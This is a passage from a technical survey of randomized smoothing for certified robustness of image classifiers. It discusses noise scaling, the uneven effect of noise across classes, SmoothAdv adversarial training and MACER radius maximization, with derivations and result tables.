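The average of four independent noise values has half their standard deviation, so the noise left after step 2 has standard deviation σ again. The base classifier gets the kind of noisy image it was trained on, so p_A is unchanged. Since the noise added to the large image had standard deviation 2σ, doubling the side length doubles the certified radius with no loss of accuracy relative to the small version.

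The doubled radius on the large image covers the same visible change as the original radius on the small one. If an attacker's change to the small image is copied onto the large one, each altered pixel becomes four, and the L2 norm of the change doubles. A radius of 1.0 is therefore a weaker guarantee per pixel on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 48 and 64, and raised σ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. After they divided the radii by the square root of the number of coordinates, the three curves of certified accuracy were similar. Enlarging a small image adds no detail, so the experiment confirms the geometric scaling but does not show whether the extra detail in a real high-resolution photograph helps further.

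The argument is also about two versions of the same picture, not two datasets. ImageNet images are seven times as wide as CIFAR-10 images, which would suggest that they tolerate seven times the noise, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of which differ only in fine detail. In the tables, raising σ from 0.25 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 23 points on ImageNet and 30 on CIFAR-10, a much smaller difference than the sizes alone would suggest. Higher resolution does not help in this way against attacks limited by the largest change to any one pixel value. For these attacks, Blum and colleagues and Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove limits that tighten as dimension grows and that training cannot remove.

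### Shrinking regions and uneven classes

Noise affects classes unevenly, which an average over all classes doesn't show. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), using networks trained and smoothed at the same σ. The last two columns give the accuracy of the worst and the best class.

| σ | Mean radius, correct images only | ACR | Worst class | Best class |
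|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 68% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 55% | 89% |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 42% | 82% |
| 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.50 | 21% | 73% |
| 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.44 | 10% | 61% |
| 2.00 | 1.40 | 0.38 | 5% | 53% |
| 3.00 | 1.80 | 0.32 | 1% | 41% |

As σ increases, the radius of correctly classified images grows, but the model classifies fewer images correctly, so the average certified radius peaks between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1. The gap between the best and worst classes grows from 25 points at σ = 0.12 to 52 at σ = 1. Cats are the worst class at both noise levels.

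Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the gap to the shape of the decision regions, the parts of the input space where the classifier returns a given class. Suppose the base classifier returns "cat" only inside a ball. Noisy copies of an image are most likely to stay inside the ball if the image is at the center, but noise moves each copy about σ√d, where d is the number of coordinates. Once that distance exceeds the ball's radius, most copies land outside, and "cat" loses its majority even at the center. At lower noise levels the region remains but shrinks from the edge inward, like the isolated regions in Pal and Sulam's proof.

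They prove that every bounded region shrinks when σ is large enough, and that a ball disappears at some finite σ. Regions that extend to infinity within a cone also shrink, by an amount proportional to σ, if the cone is narrow enough. For CIFAR-10, any cone whose sides are within 83 degrees of its axis is narrow enough. With two classes, however, a flat boundary stays where it is.

The theorem on balls implies a threshold for σ. All images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fit into a ball of radius √d/2. If a class's region lies inside that ball, no image of the class can get a certificate once σ reaches about 0.71, whatever the image size. That value is well within the range practitioners use, but the class regions of networks trained with noise probably extend outside the ball. Many pixel values in the noisy training images are below 0 or above 1, so these networks learn to label points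 far outside it. The worst class in the table still has 21% accuracy at σ = 1, so its region has evidently not vanished.

### Why noise training need not repair this

Smoothing a network trained without noise leaves its class accuracies very uneven. Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed standard CIFAR-10 networks whose class accuracies ranged from 78% to 96% before smoothing. At σ = 0.5, the best class had 98% accuracy and more than three quarters of the classes had 0%. The smoothed classifier predicted one class for almost every input, so its overall accuracy was close to chance.

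Training with noise helps because it pushes decision boundaries outward around compact classes, which have more of their images near a boundary. At σ = 0.12, it raises the worst class's accuracy from 0% to 67%. But this expansion does not necessarily match the later shrinkage from smoothing, and in some cases it creates the imbalance between classes.

Mohapatra and colleagues prove this with points on a line. For example, class 1 could be half of the inputs, all at 0, and class 2 the other half, with 45% of all inputs at −1 and 5% at 150. A classifier with boundaries halfway between the groups classifies every input correctly, both before and after smoothing with σ = 3. But when training adds noise with σ = 3, the noisy inputs from 0 and −1 overlap almost completely, and slightly more of them belong to class 1 (50% of all inputs against 45%). The best classifier for the noisy data therefore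 assigns the point −1 to class 1, and smoothing does not change this, so accuracy is 100% on class 1 and 10% on class 2.

A further experiment tested whether the usual training uses too few noisy copies of each image. With 10 copies instead of one, accuracy on the worst class at σ = 1 rose from 22% to 28%. With 25 copies it was 27%, and with 50 it fell to 3%. Mohapatra and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a more fundamental problem with noise training. The small gains with 10 and 25 copies support their interpretation, but the drop at 50 looks more like an optimization failure, since a more exact estimate of the same loss should not make its minimum worse.

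It is also uncertain how much of the class gap comes from geometry. Cats may depend more than ships on fine detail that noise removes, which would produce the same pattern without any shrinking. Whatever its cause, the gap is a problem for a user who cares about a particular class. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) adds a training penalty intended to raise the certified accuracy of the worst class.

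### What the costs mean for the choice

Súkeník and colleagues point out that increasing σ raises the sampling ceiling but hurts clean accuracy and balance between classes. Mohapatra and colleagues recommend limiting the use of large σ and suggest fitting the training noise to the geometry of the data.

These results support using the smallest σ that gives acceptable certified accuracy at the target radius, after checking its accuracy on each class. On CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 and σ = 1 both certify 22% of the images at radius 1.0, and their average certified radii are nearly equal. But the classifier at σ = 0.5 has 66% clean accuracy, compared with 47% at σ = 1, and its accuracy on its worst class is twice as high. Choosing σ = 1 makes sense only for users who need radii well above 1.0.

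## Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier (2019)

Adversarial training uses an attack to alter each training image slightly so that the network's loss rises, then trains the network on the altered image with the original label. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates this as minimizing the maximum loss in a small neighborhood of each image.

Adversarially trained networks resist known attacks fairly well, but a stronger attack might still break them. In 2019, Salman and colleagues combined adversarial training with randomized smoothing in a method called SmoothAdv. They attacked the smoothed classifier, added Gaussian noise to the attacked image, and trained the base network on the noisy result. They kept the certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues, so any gain in certified accuracy comes from a better base classifier. *Robustifying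 Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) similarly describes the method as adversarial training of the base classifier on examples generated from the smoothed one.

### What the attack maximizes

An attack that follows gradients needs a differentiable target, so SmoothAdv attacks the soft smoothed classifier instead of the vote-counting one. Let F_y(x) be the softmax value that the base network gives to the true class y. For an image x, the attack looks for

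x̂ = the point x′ within distance ε of x that maximizes −log E[F_y(x′ + η)]

Here η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The symbol ε, which stood for the noise in earlier formulas, is now the user-chosen attack radius. The expression is the cross-entropy of the soft smoothed classifier at x′. Because the logarithm is increasing, the attack searches for the point where the true class has its lowest average softmax value.

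Salman and colleagues also derive this objective from the vote-counting classifier. If the network's class scores are multiplied by a number β before the softmax, a large β pushes each softmax value toward 0 or 1, and the average approaches the true share of votes. SmoothAdv uses β = 1. A larger β would approximate the vote share more closely but make the objective harder to optimize, and they left open whether using one would improve the attack. In their experiments, adversarial examples found by attacking the soft version also worked well against the vote-counting one.

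### The log of the average and the average of the logs

Cohen and colleagues had already attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier to see how tight their radius was. Their attack maximized the average cross-entropy over noisy copies, E[−log F_y(x′ + η)]. It differs from SmoothAdv only in taking the logarithm before averaging.

Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.1 on another. SmoothAdv averages these probabilities to 0.5 and then computes the loss, which is 0.69. The other attack computes the loss for each copy, 0.11 and 2.30, and then averages the losses to 1.20.

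The two objectives can also rank perturbations differently. Suppose there are two classes, and one perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.4 on both copies, while another gives it 0.99 on one copy and 0.05 on the other. The first lowers the average to 0.40, so the soft smoothed classifier gets the image wrong. The second lowers it only to 0.52, so the classifier is still right. The log of the average correctly ranks the first perturbation as more damaging, with a loss of 0.92 against 0.65. The average of the logs ranks the second as more damaging, with a loss of 1.50 against 0.92, because the copy with probability 0.05 dominates the average.

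SmoothAdv concentrates on the noisy copies whose classification is still in doubt. With two classes, a copy with true-class softmax value F influences SmoothAdv's step in proportion to F(1 − F), which is largest when F is 0.5 and close to zero when the network is confident either way. In the averaged-loss attack, the influence is proportional to 1 − F, so a copy with F = 0.01 has almost the maximum influence, although the network already misclassifies it and lowering F further would not help the attack.

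Salman and colleagues describe the averaged-loss attack as a search for an adversarial example of the base network that is robust to Gaussian noise, whereas SmoothAdv attacks the smoothed classifier. They consider this difference crucial in practice and note that Cohen and colleagues found the averaged-loss attack ineffective.

### The training loop

SmoothAdv estimates the average over the noise from m samples. One training step runs as follows:

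1. For each image x in the batch, draw m noise vectors η₁, …, η_m from N(0, σ²I), and start the attack at x′ = x.
2. Add each noise vector to x′, run the network on the m noisy copies, and average the softmax values of the true class.
3. Compute the gradient of minus the logarithm of that average with respect to x′, and move x′ a small distance in the direction that raises the loss. If x′ leaves the ball of radius ε around x, bring it back to the edge.
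4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken T steps, always with the same m noise vectors. The final point is x̂.
5. Add the same m noise vectors to x̂, which gives m training examples with the original label y.
6. Update the network's weights with the ordinary cross-entropy loss on these examples.

Steps 2 to 4 are a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard multi-step attack in adversarial training, with a step length of 2ε/T. Salman and colleagues reuse the same noise at every step because they expect this to stabilize the attack. With new noise at each step, the loss would change partly because of the noise and not only because x′ moved. They also start training with ε = 0 and raise it to its full value over the first ten passes through the data.

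They tried a second attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), which looks for the closest adversarial example instead of the most damaging one within the ball. Both attacks use the same gradient estimate.

Step 6 uses the average of the logs, the same loss as Gaussian training. This is consistent with the attack because, by Jensen's inequality, lowering that loss also lowers an upper bound on the soft smoothed classifier's loss at x̂. The bound is not useful for the attack itself, which can raise it without raising the smoothed classifier's loss.

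SmoothAdv needs about m(T + 1) forward and backward passes per image, compared with one in Gaussian training. With m = 8 noise samples and T = 10 attack steps, that is 88 passes. On CIFAR-10, training took from a few hours to a few days on one graphics card, depending on m and T. On ImageNet, the researchers used only one noise sample and one or two attack steps. Training times on four cards ranged from two days for Gaussian training to six days for SmoothAdv.

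### How good the gradient estimate is

Step 3 uses what statisticians call a plug-in estimator, which puts a sample average in place of the true one:

∇ [−log((1/m) Σ F_y(x′ + η_i))]

The estimator approaches the true gradient as m grows, but it is biased at any finite m because the expected logarithm of a sample average differs from the logarithm of the true average. With m = 1, it estimates the gradient of the averaged-loss objective that SmoothAdv is meant to replace.

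Salman and colleagues tested SmoothAdv on the CIFAR-10 networks of Cohen and colleagues. With 20 steps and m = 1, it was weaker than an ordinary PGD attack on the base network alone. It became stronger as m rose to 128 but did not noticeably improve beyond that. During training, an m above 8 was impractical.

They also tested an unbiased estimator. Since the logarithm does not change which point is worst, the attack can lower the average softmax value directly, and a result called Stein's lemma gives the gradient of that average:

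∇ E[F_y(x′ + η)] = E[(η/σ²) · F_y(x′ + η)]

The right-hand side contains no gradient of the network. It averages the noise vectors, weighting each by the softmax value the network returns for the corresponding noisy copy. If copies displaced in some direction tend to get higher values, the average points in that direction, and the attack moves in the opposite one. The method needs less memory because it runs the network only forward. It works even if F_y is a plain vote of 0 or 1, so it could attack the vote-counting classifier without the soft approximation.

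In practice the attack was weak, and Salman and colleagues suspect that its gradient estimates vary too much from sample to sample. A rough calculation for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 supports this. The vector η/σ² has a length of about 111, so with softmax values around 0.5, each sample contributes a vector of length 55 in a nearly random direction. The true gradient's length is at most 0.4/σ, or 0.8. Averaging 128 samples reduces the random part only to about 5, six times the largest possible gradient. Making the two equal would take nearly 5,000 samples per attack step. The plug-in estimator avoids most of this variation because the network's own gradient already indicates which direction matters.

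### Why a heuristic attack leaves the certificate valid

Adversarial training alone does not guarantee robustness, and SmoothAdv's attack is only approximate. It takes few steps, uses at most eight noise samples, and targets softmax values instead of votes, so it will often miss the worst point in the ball. The certificate is still as reliable as with any other training method, because certification does not use the attack. It counts the trained network's votes on fresh noisy copies of the input, and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any base classifier. If a poor attack has produced a poor network, p_A is low, so the radius is small or the procedure abstains.

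### Why it enlarges the radius

Training at x̂ can help even though the certificate for x depends only on the votes around x. This is partly because x̂ is meant to be the worst point in the ball. If training gives the true class a high average softmax value there, the average at x should be at least as high.

The attack also changes which images contribute most to the loss. Salman and colleagues give a second proof of the certificate that makes this easy to calculate. They show that when an input moves by a distance t, Φ⁻¹ of a class's smoothed probability changes by at most t/σ. As in the original proof, the worst case is a flat boundary, where the change is exactly t/σ. The bound also holds for average softmax values, not just vote shares.

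If σ = 0.5 and the average softmax value of the true class is 0.99 at an easy image, the loss is only 0.01, so training does little to improve it. In the worst case, an attack with ε = 1 lowers Φ⁻¹ of this value from 2.33 to 0.33. The value falls to 0.63 and the loss rises to 0.47, 46 times as large as before. For a harder image with a value of 0.6, the same attack raises the loss only about sixfold, from 0.51 to 3.21.

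The harder image still has the larger loss, but the easy image's loss has grown by a much larger factor. SmoothAdv therefore keeps training to raise p_A on easy images, where a small increase adds a lot to the radius. Attacks on real networks are weaker than this worst case, so the shift in emphasis toward easy images is probably smaller.

### Certified accuracy

The tables give the certified accuracy, in percent, that Salman and colleagues report for the best network at each radius. The Gaussian training columns show results from Cohen and colleagues.

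ImageNet:

| Radius | Gaussian training | SmoothAdv |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 56 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 45 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 38 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 28 |
| 2.5 | 15 | 26 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 20 |
| 3.5 | 9 | 17 |

CIFAR-10:

| Radius | Gaussian training | SmoothAdv |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 58 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 48 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 38 |
| 1.25 | 17 | 33 |
| 1.5 | 13 | 29 |
| 1.75 | 10 | 24 |
| 2.0 | 7 | 18 |
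| 2.25 | 4 | 16 |

Certified accuracy rose by 7 to 11 points on ImageNet and 11 to 16 on CIFAR-10. The relative gains were largest at large radii, where certified accuracy often doubled or nearly doubled. Pre-training or extra unlabeled images raised some of the CIFAR-10 figures further, mostly at small radii.

The last three CIFAR-10 gains are probably a little overstated. For the Gaussian-trained network at σ = 1, the paper's detailed tables give 12%, 10% and 8%, but its summary gives 10%, 7% and 4%.

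SmoothAdv makes networks more robust as well as easier to certify. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues attacked the networks of Cohen and colleagues and measured how many images those networks still classified correctly. SmoothAdv's certified accuracy was higher than the older networks' accuracy under attack.

The certificates also cover attacks that can change each pixel value by only a limited amount. If each of an image's d pixel values changes by at most a, the L2 norm of the change is at most a√d. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.435 therefore covers changes of up to 2/255 in every pixel value. Salman and colleagues' best network certified 68.2% of the images at that radius, compared with 63.8% for the best earlier result they list.

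### How much of the gain comes from the attack

Each number in the SmoothAdv columns comes from the best of many networks. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues searched over four noise levels, four attack radii, four values of m, five values of T and both attacks, which gives 640 combinations in the full grid. The detailed tables list more than 300 networks. The baseline had one network per noise level, so choosing the best network on the test set favors SmoothAdv.

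However, this cannot explain most of the gain. The detailed tables list 16 networks trained with ten-step PGD attacks and σ = 0.25, with different values of ε and m. Each certifies between 46% and 57% of the images at radius 0.5, compared with 43% for the Gaussian-trained network at the same σ. Picking one of these settings at random would still have produced a gain, though usually less than the 15 points in the summary table.

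The CIFAR-10 comparison is also hard to interpret because SmoothAdv differs from the baseline in more than the attack. Salman and colleagues changed the number of passes through the data to 150, and networks with m above 1 are trained on several noisy copies of each image at every update. Their experiments do not include Gaussian training with the same number of passes and copies, which would separate these effects. On ImageNet, they kept the number of passes unchanged and used m = 1, so the attack is the main difference from the baseline, and the gain of 7 to 11 points is better evidence that the attack helps.

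Those ImageNet results used one noise sample, so the log of the average and the average of the logs were identical. The gains must therefore come from attacking a noisy copy of each image and then training on it, not from taking the log and the average in the right order.

### What the ablations show

Salman and colleagues compared SmoothAdv with two simpler methods that attack only the base network, at the clean image. One trains on the attacked image as it is, and the other adds Gaussian noise before training. With two attack steps, m = 1, and the best σ and ε for each radius, SmoothAdv gave higher certified accuracy overall.

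Since m was 1 in this experiment too, the main difference from the second method is where the attack computes its gradient. SmoothAdv computes it at the noisy copy the network is about to train on, while the simpler methods compute it at the clean image. Noisy copies almost never fall near the clean image, and a direction that is harmful there may not be harmful once the noise is added.

**More noise samples.** Networks trained with a larger m tended to have higher certified accuracy. With ten-step PGD, σ = 0.25 and ε = 1, raising m from 1 to 8 increased clean accuracy from 63% to 74% and certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 56% to 67%. At radius 0.75, certified accuracy rose only from 46% to 47%.

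A likely reason is that an attack on a single noisy copy is too specialized. It can exploit weaknesses of the base network at that exact point, most of which would disappear in the average over the noise. Training against it uses the network's capacity to resist attacks that don't threaten the smoothed classifier. A perturbation that has to work on eight copies at once is closer to an attack on the smoothed classifier. The additional noisy training examples may also have helped.

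Increasing the attack radius ε lowers certified accuracy at small certified radii and raises it at large ones. The table shows this effect, with accuracy in percent, for CIFAR-10 networks trained with ten-step PGD, σ = 0.5 and m = 1.

| Training | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 65 | 55 | 41 | 32 | 23 | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| ε = 0.25 | 62 | 54 | 44 | 36 | 27 | 22 | 14 | 10 |
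| ε = 0.5 | 63 | 54 | 45 | 37 | 31 | 26 | 19 | 13 |
| ε = 1 | 55 | 51 | 45 | 38 | 33 | 28 | 24 | 18 |
| ε = 2 | 49 | 46 | 42 | 37 | 35 | 31 | 26 | 23 |

At radius 0.75, the four SmoothAdv networks have almost the same certified accuracy. As ε increases from 0.25 to 2, clean accuracy falls by 13 points and certified accuracy at radius 1.75 rises by the same amount. So ε is a second control over the trade-off between accuracy and radius. Unlike σ, it does not change the largest radius that sampling can certify.

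With the DDN attack, the same change in ε has a much smaller effect. Clean accuracy falls only from 67% to 64%, and certified accuracy at radius 1.75 rises from 7% to 11%. This fits the design of DDN, which searches for the nearest adversarial example and so is less affected by the size of the ball.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Salman and colleagues sometimes saw small drops in clean accuracy, which they describe as a well-known effect of adversarial training. On ImageNet, the best network for radius 0.5 had 65% clean accuracy, compared with 67% for Gaussian training. The table above shows that a large ε can lower clean accuracy much more.

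Adversarial training does not always reduce clean accuracy. A CIFAR-10 network trained with σ = 0.25, ε = 0.25, m = 8 and ten-step PGD reached 82% clean accuracy, against 75% for the Gaussian-trained network in the same table. Its certified accuracy was also higher at radii 0.5 and 0.75. Longer training and extra noisy copies may explain part of the improvement.

SmoothAdv can also allow a lower noise level for the same target radius. The best Gaussian-trained CIFAR-10 network at radii 1.25 to 1.75 uses σ = 1 and has 47% clean accuracy. The best SmoothAdv network at those radii has 53%, and its results match those of networks trained at σ = 0.5. The best SmoothAdv network has lower clean accuracy, 44%, only at radii of 2.0 and above, where smoothing with σ = 0.5 cannot certify any inputs.

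For the σ = 1 networks, the certification procedure abstained on 29.5% of the images after Gaussian training and on 13.2% after SmoothAdv, a change that clean accuracy does not show. Correct answers also fell, from 47% to about 44%, so the share of wrong answers must have risen from about 24% to about 43%. SmoothAdv made the base network's votes more consistent, including on images that it gets wrong. Each of those wrong answers comes with a certified radius, because the certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. This matters to users who would prefer an abstention to a wrong answer.

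The pattern fits the shift in emphasis toward easy images. Sun and colleagues later saw a similar effect in their training method, which uses an attack to find useful noise for very easy inputs. More attack steps improved results at larger radii but lowered clean accuracy, which they attribute to training putting relatively less emphasis on hard inputs.

### Practical drawbacks

SmoothAdv is difficult to use because a practitioner has to choose σ, ε, m, T and the type of attack, and the best combination depends on the target radius. A few of the CIFAR-10 runs failed completely. With σ = 0.5, ε = 2, m = 8 and ten-step PGD, the network had 9% accuracy at every radius up to 1.75, although the same σ, ε and m with two-step PGD gave some of the best results at large radii. Accuracy near 10% that does not fall with the radius suggests that the network is robust only because it gives nearly every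 image the same label.

Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, criticize adversarial training for its sensitivity to settings and the computation it adds. Zhai and colleagues report that their attack-free method took 39% less training time on ImageNet.

Jeong and Shin's more basic objection is that training on the soft approximation of the smoothed classifier in effect excludes many base classifiers that would be just as good once smoothed. The certificate counts votes, so a base network only needs to rank the true class first on each noisy copy, by any margin. With two classes, a network that gives the true class a probability of 0.55 on every copy already wins every vote, but the soft objective still assigns it a loss of 0.60 and pushes its confidence toward 1.

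## Maximizing the certified radius directly (2020)

MACER ("maximizing the certified radius"), which Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains the base classifier without any attack. For each training image, the method estimates the radius that smoothing would give and adjusts the network's weights to enlarge it. SmoothAdv enlarges the radius only indirectly, and its attack takes up most of the training time.

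The certified radius cannot be used unchanged in a loss function because it depends on a count of votes, which has no usable gradient, and on Φ⁻¹, which becomes extremely steep near 1. Zhai and colleagues therefore looked for a loss that is never smaller than the error it replaces, has a usable gradient, and stays numerically stable.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose the target is a certified radius of at least r. The smoothed classifier g can miss it by giving the wrong class, or by giving the right class with a radius R below r. The two cannot happen together, so the error on an image x with true class y is a sum:

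error = 1{g(x) ≠ y} + 1{g(x) = y and R < r}

Averaged over the test set, this is one minus the certified accuracy at r. Each term is either 0 or 1, so it has no useful gradient. MACER therefore replaces both terms with upper bounds that gradient descent can minimize.

Cross-entropy replaces the first term. With natural logarithms, a misclassified image can have a cross-entropy as low as 0.69, so the bound strictly holds only if the cross-entropy is multiplied by about 1.44. This is harmless because the factor only changes the balance between the two terms, which the user sets anyway.

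A hinge loss replaces the second term. It falls in a straight line as the radius grows, reaches zero and stays there:

λ · max{r + b − R, 0} · 1{g(x) = y}

Here b is a safety margin and λ is a weight of at least 1/b. If R is below r, the expression in braces exceeds b, so the loss exceeds 1, as the bound requires. With r = 0.5, b = 0.25 and λ = 4, an image with a radius of 0.4 has a loss of 1.4. The loss falls to 1 at a radius of 0.5 and to zero at 0.75.

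### A radius with a gradient

To make R differentiable, MACER replaces the vote shares with the averages from the soft smoothed classifier. Let q_y be the average softmax value of the true class over the noise, and q_o the highest average among the other classes. The soft radius is

R_soft = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q_y) − Φ⁻¹(q_o))

This has the same form as the full two-probability certificate of Cohen and colleagues, and it is a valid certificate for the soft smoothed classifier. The proof uses Salman and colleagues' result that moving the input by a distance d changes Φ⁻¹ of each average by at most d/σ. The gap between the two terms therefore shrinks by at most 2d/σ, so the true class still has the highest average for any d below R_soft.

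Zhai and colleagues also tried certifying with the soft radius. On nine CIFAR-10 networks, counting votes consistently gave larger radii, partly because the known confidence bounds are tighter for counts than for averages of arbitrary values. MACER therefore uses the soft radius only in training.

The multiplier on the class scores, β, also called the inverse temperature, determines how closely the soft radius follows the real one. MACER uses β = 16 in most experiments, compared with 1 in SmoothAdv. With two classes, a network that gives the true class a softmax value of 0.55 on every noisy copy at β = 1 gives it 0.96 at β = 16. This is much closer to the unanimous vote the network would actually get, which weakens Jeong and Shin's objection that soft training undervalues such networks. Zhai and colleagues found training stable as long as the large β applied only to the hinge term, so the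 cross-entropy term still rewards confidence in the usual way.

### The exploding gradient

The derivative of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density. Far out in the tail, φ is close to zero, so the derivative is very large. It is about 2.6 at p = 0.6, 37.5 at 0.99, nearly 300 at 0.999 and 2,500 at 0.9999. If a loss simply maximized the radius, its gradient would include this factor with no upper limit.

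The hinge limits the derivative of Φ⁻¹(q_y) with respect to q_y. The hinge reaches zero when the gap ξ = Φ⁻¹(q_y) − Φ⁻¹(q_o) reaches γ = 2(r + b)/σ, and from that point the image contributes no gradient from the robustness loss. The class averages sum to one, so q_o is at most 1 − q_y, and ξ is at least 2Φ⁻¹(q_y). Any image with a robustness loss must therefore have Φ⁻¹(q_y) below γ/2. At the usual setting of γ = 8, q_y is then below 0.99997 and the derivative is below about 7,500. The proof by Zhai and colleagues uses the looser limit Φ⁻¹(q_y) ≤ γ, which is enough to show that the derivative is bounded but would allow values around 10¹⁴.

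The softmax cancels most of the factor of 7,500, which could otherwise still make training unstable. The table shows this for two classes, with the same softmax value on every noisy copy, σ = 0.25, λ = 12 and, for simplicity, β = 1. The last two columns show how fast each part of the loss falls as the network raises the true class's score relative to the other's.

| Softmax value of the true class | Derivative of Φ⁻¹ | Slope from cross-entropy | Slope from the hinge |
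|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.40 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 5.7 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 37.5 | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| 0.999 | 297 | 0.001 | 0.9 |

As the average approaches 1, the softmax flattens slightly faster than Φ⁻¹ steepens, so the product of their slopes stays moderate. The gradient would still be undefined if the computer rounded the average to exactly 1, where Φ⁻¹ is infinite, but the hinge switches off well before that point.

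The table also shows why the hinge enlarges radii. As p_A rises from 0.6 to 0.999, the cross-entropy slope falls by a factor of 400, while the hinge slope only halves. MACER therefore keeps raising p_A on easy images, as SmoothAdv does, but without an attack.

### The complete loss

The average over the noise comes from k noisy copies of each image. The loss for one image is

−log q̂_y + (λσ/2) · max{γ − ξ̂, 0} · 1{q̂_y is the largest average}

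where the hats mark estimates from the k copies. At each step, the training program draws the copies, averages their softmax values, finds the images whose true class has the highest average, computes ξ̂ for those images, and updates the weights once. The cross-entropy term takes the logarithm after averaging, whereas Gaussian training uses the average of the logarithms.

The robustness term applies only to images that the soft smoothed classifier already gets right, because a misclassified image has no radius to enlarge. As a result, the loss jumps when an image becomes correctly classified. With two classes and the settings σ = 0.25, λ = 12 and γ = 8, an image with q_y = 0.4 has a total loss of 0.9. If q_y rises to 0.51, the hinge term is added and the loss becomes 12.6. The jump does not stop gradient descent from raising q_y, because the loss falls as q_y rises on both sides of it. But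 misclassified images get only the cross-entropy gradient, and they share the network's weights with correctly classified images, which get a steeper one.

This may be why the method needed a different schedule at σ = 1, where the network classifies fewer images correctly. For that noise level, Zhai and colleagues started training with λ = 0 and raised it to 12 after the learning rate dropped. The cross-entropy term could then increase the number of correctly classified images before the hinge term began to favor images that were already correct.

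### What each setting does

Zhai and colleagues varied the four settings one at a time on CIFAR-10.

The number of copies, k, matters more at higher noise. Raising it from 1 to 16 increased the ACR from 0.448 to 0.556 at σ = 0.25, and from 0.306 to 0.712 at σ = 0.5. With a single copy at σ = 0.5, clean accuracy was only 36%, and the ACR was below the 0.491 from Gaussian training. One copy gives a poor estimate of the average over the noise, so the estimated radius is mostly random.

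Increasing the weight λ trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy at larger radii. At σ = 0.5, raising λ from 0 to 16 lowered clean accuracy from 69% to 60% and raised certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 6% to 21%. The highest ACR, 0.726, came at λ = 4.

The run with λ = 0 also shows how much of the improvement depends on the radius term. It used only cross-entropy, but with 16 copies of each image and 440 passes through the data instead of 150. At σ = 0.25 its ACR was 0.488, compared with 0.416 for Gaussian training and 0.556 for full MACER, so about half of the gain doesn't need the radius term. At σ = 0.5, only a tenth of the gain was achieved without it. The extra copies and longer training also explain why clean accuracy at σ = 0.25 rose from 75% with Gaussian training to 81% with MACER, since the λ = 0 run reached 82%.

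MACER trains the classifier to increase an image's radius only up to γσ/2, where γ is the hinge position. At σ = 0.5, γ = 2 puts this limit at 0.5, and only 6% of images were certified at a radius of 1.5. With γ = 8, the limit is 2.0, just above the largest radius that sampling can certify, and 23% of images were certified at 1.5. Values of γ from 6 to 12 gave nearly the same ACR.

Values of β between 2 and 32 worked about equally well. With β = 64, the ACR fell from 0.556 to 0.517 at σ = 0.25 and from 0.712 to 0.579 at σ = 0.5. A softmax that sharp behaves almost like a vote, so most noisy copies give almost no gradient.

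### Results

For each noise level, Zhai and colleagues compared MACER with the SmoothAdv network with the highest ACR among the hundreds Salman and colleagues released. MACER had the higher ACR in all six comparisons.

| Dataset and σ | Gaussian training | SmoothAdv | MACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.416 | 0.538 | **0.556** |
| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | 0.491 | 0.709 | **0.726** |
| CIFAR-10, 1.00 | 0.458 | 0.787 | **0.792** |
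| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.470 | 0.528 | **0.544** |
| ImageNet, 0.50 | 0.720 | 0.815 | **0.831** |
| ImageNet, 1.00 | 0.863 | 1.003 | **1.008** |

MACER's advantage over Gaussian training is large, but its lead over SmoothAdv is only 0.005 to 0.018, which is weak evidence that it is the better method. Small changes to MACER's settings moved its score by similar amounts with no clear pattern. At σ = 0.5, for example, λ values of 4, 8 and 16 gave 0.726, 0.700 and 0.711.

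Certified accuracy at each radius shows a clearer difference. The tables give percentages, with the higher value in bold.

CIFAR-10:

| Radius | SmoothAdv, σ = 0.25 | MACER, σ = 0.25 | SmoothAdv, σ = 0.5 | MACER, σ = 0.5 | SmoothAdv, σ = 1 | MACER, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 | **81** | 50 | **66** | 45 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 67 | **71** | 46 | **60** | 41 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 57 | **59** | 44 | **53** | 38 | 38 |
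| 0.75 | **47** | 43 | 40 | **46** | 35 | 35 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 38 | 38 | 32 | 32 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0 | **33** | 29 | 28 | **29** |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | **29** | 19 | 25 | 25 |
| 1.75 | 0 | 0 | **23** | 12 | 22 | 22 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **19** | 18 |
| 2.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **17** | 16 |

ImageNet:
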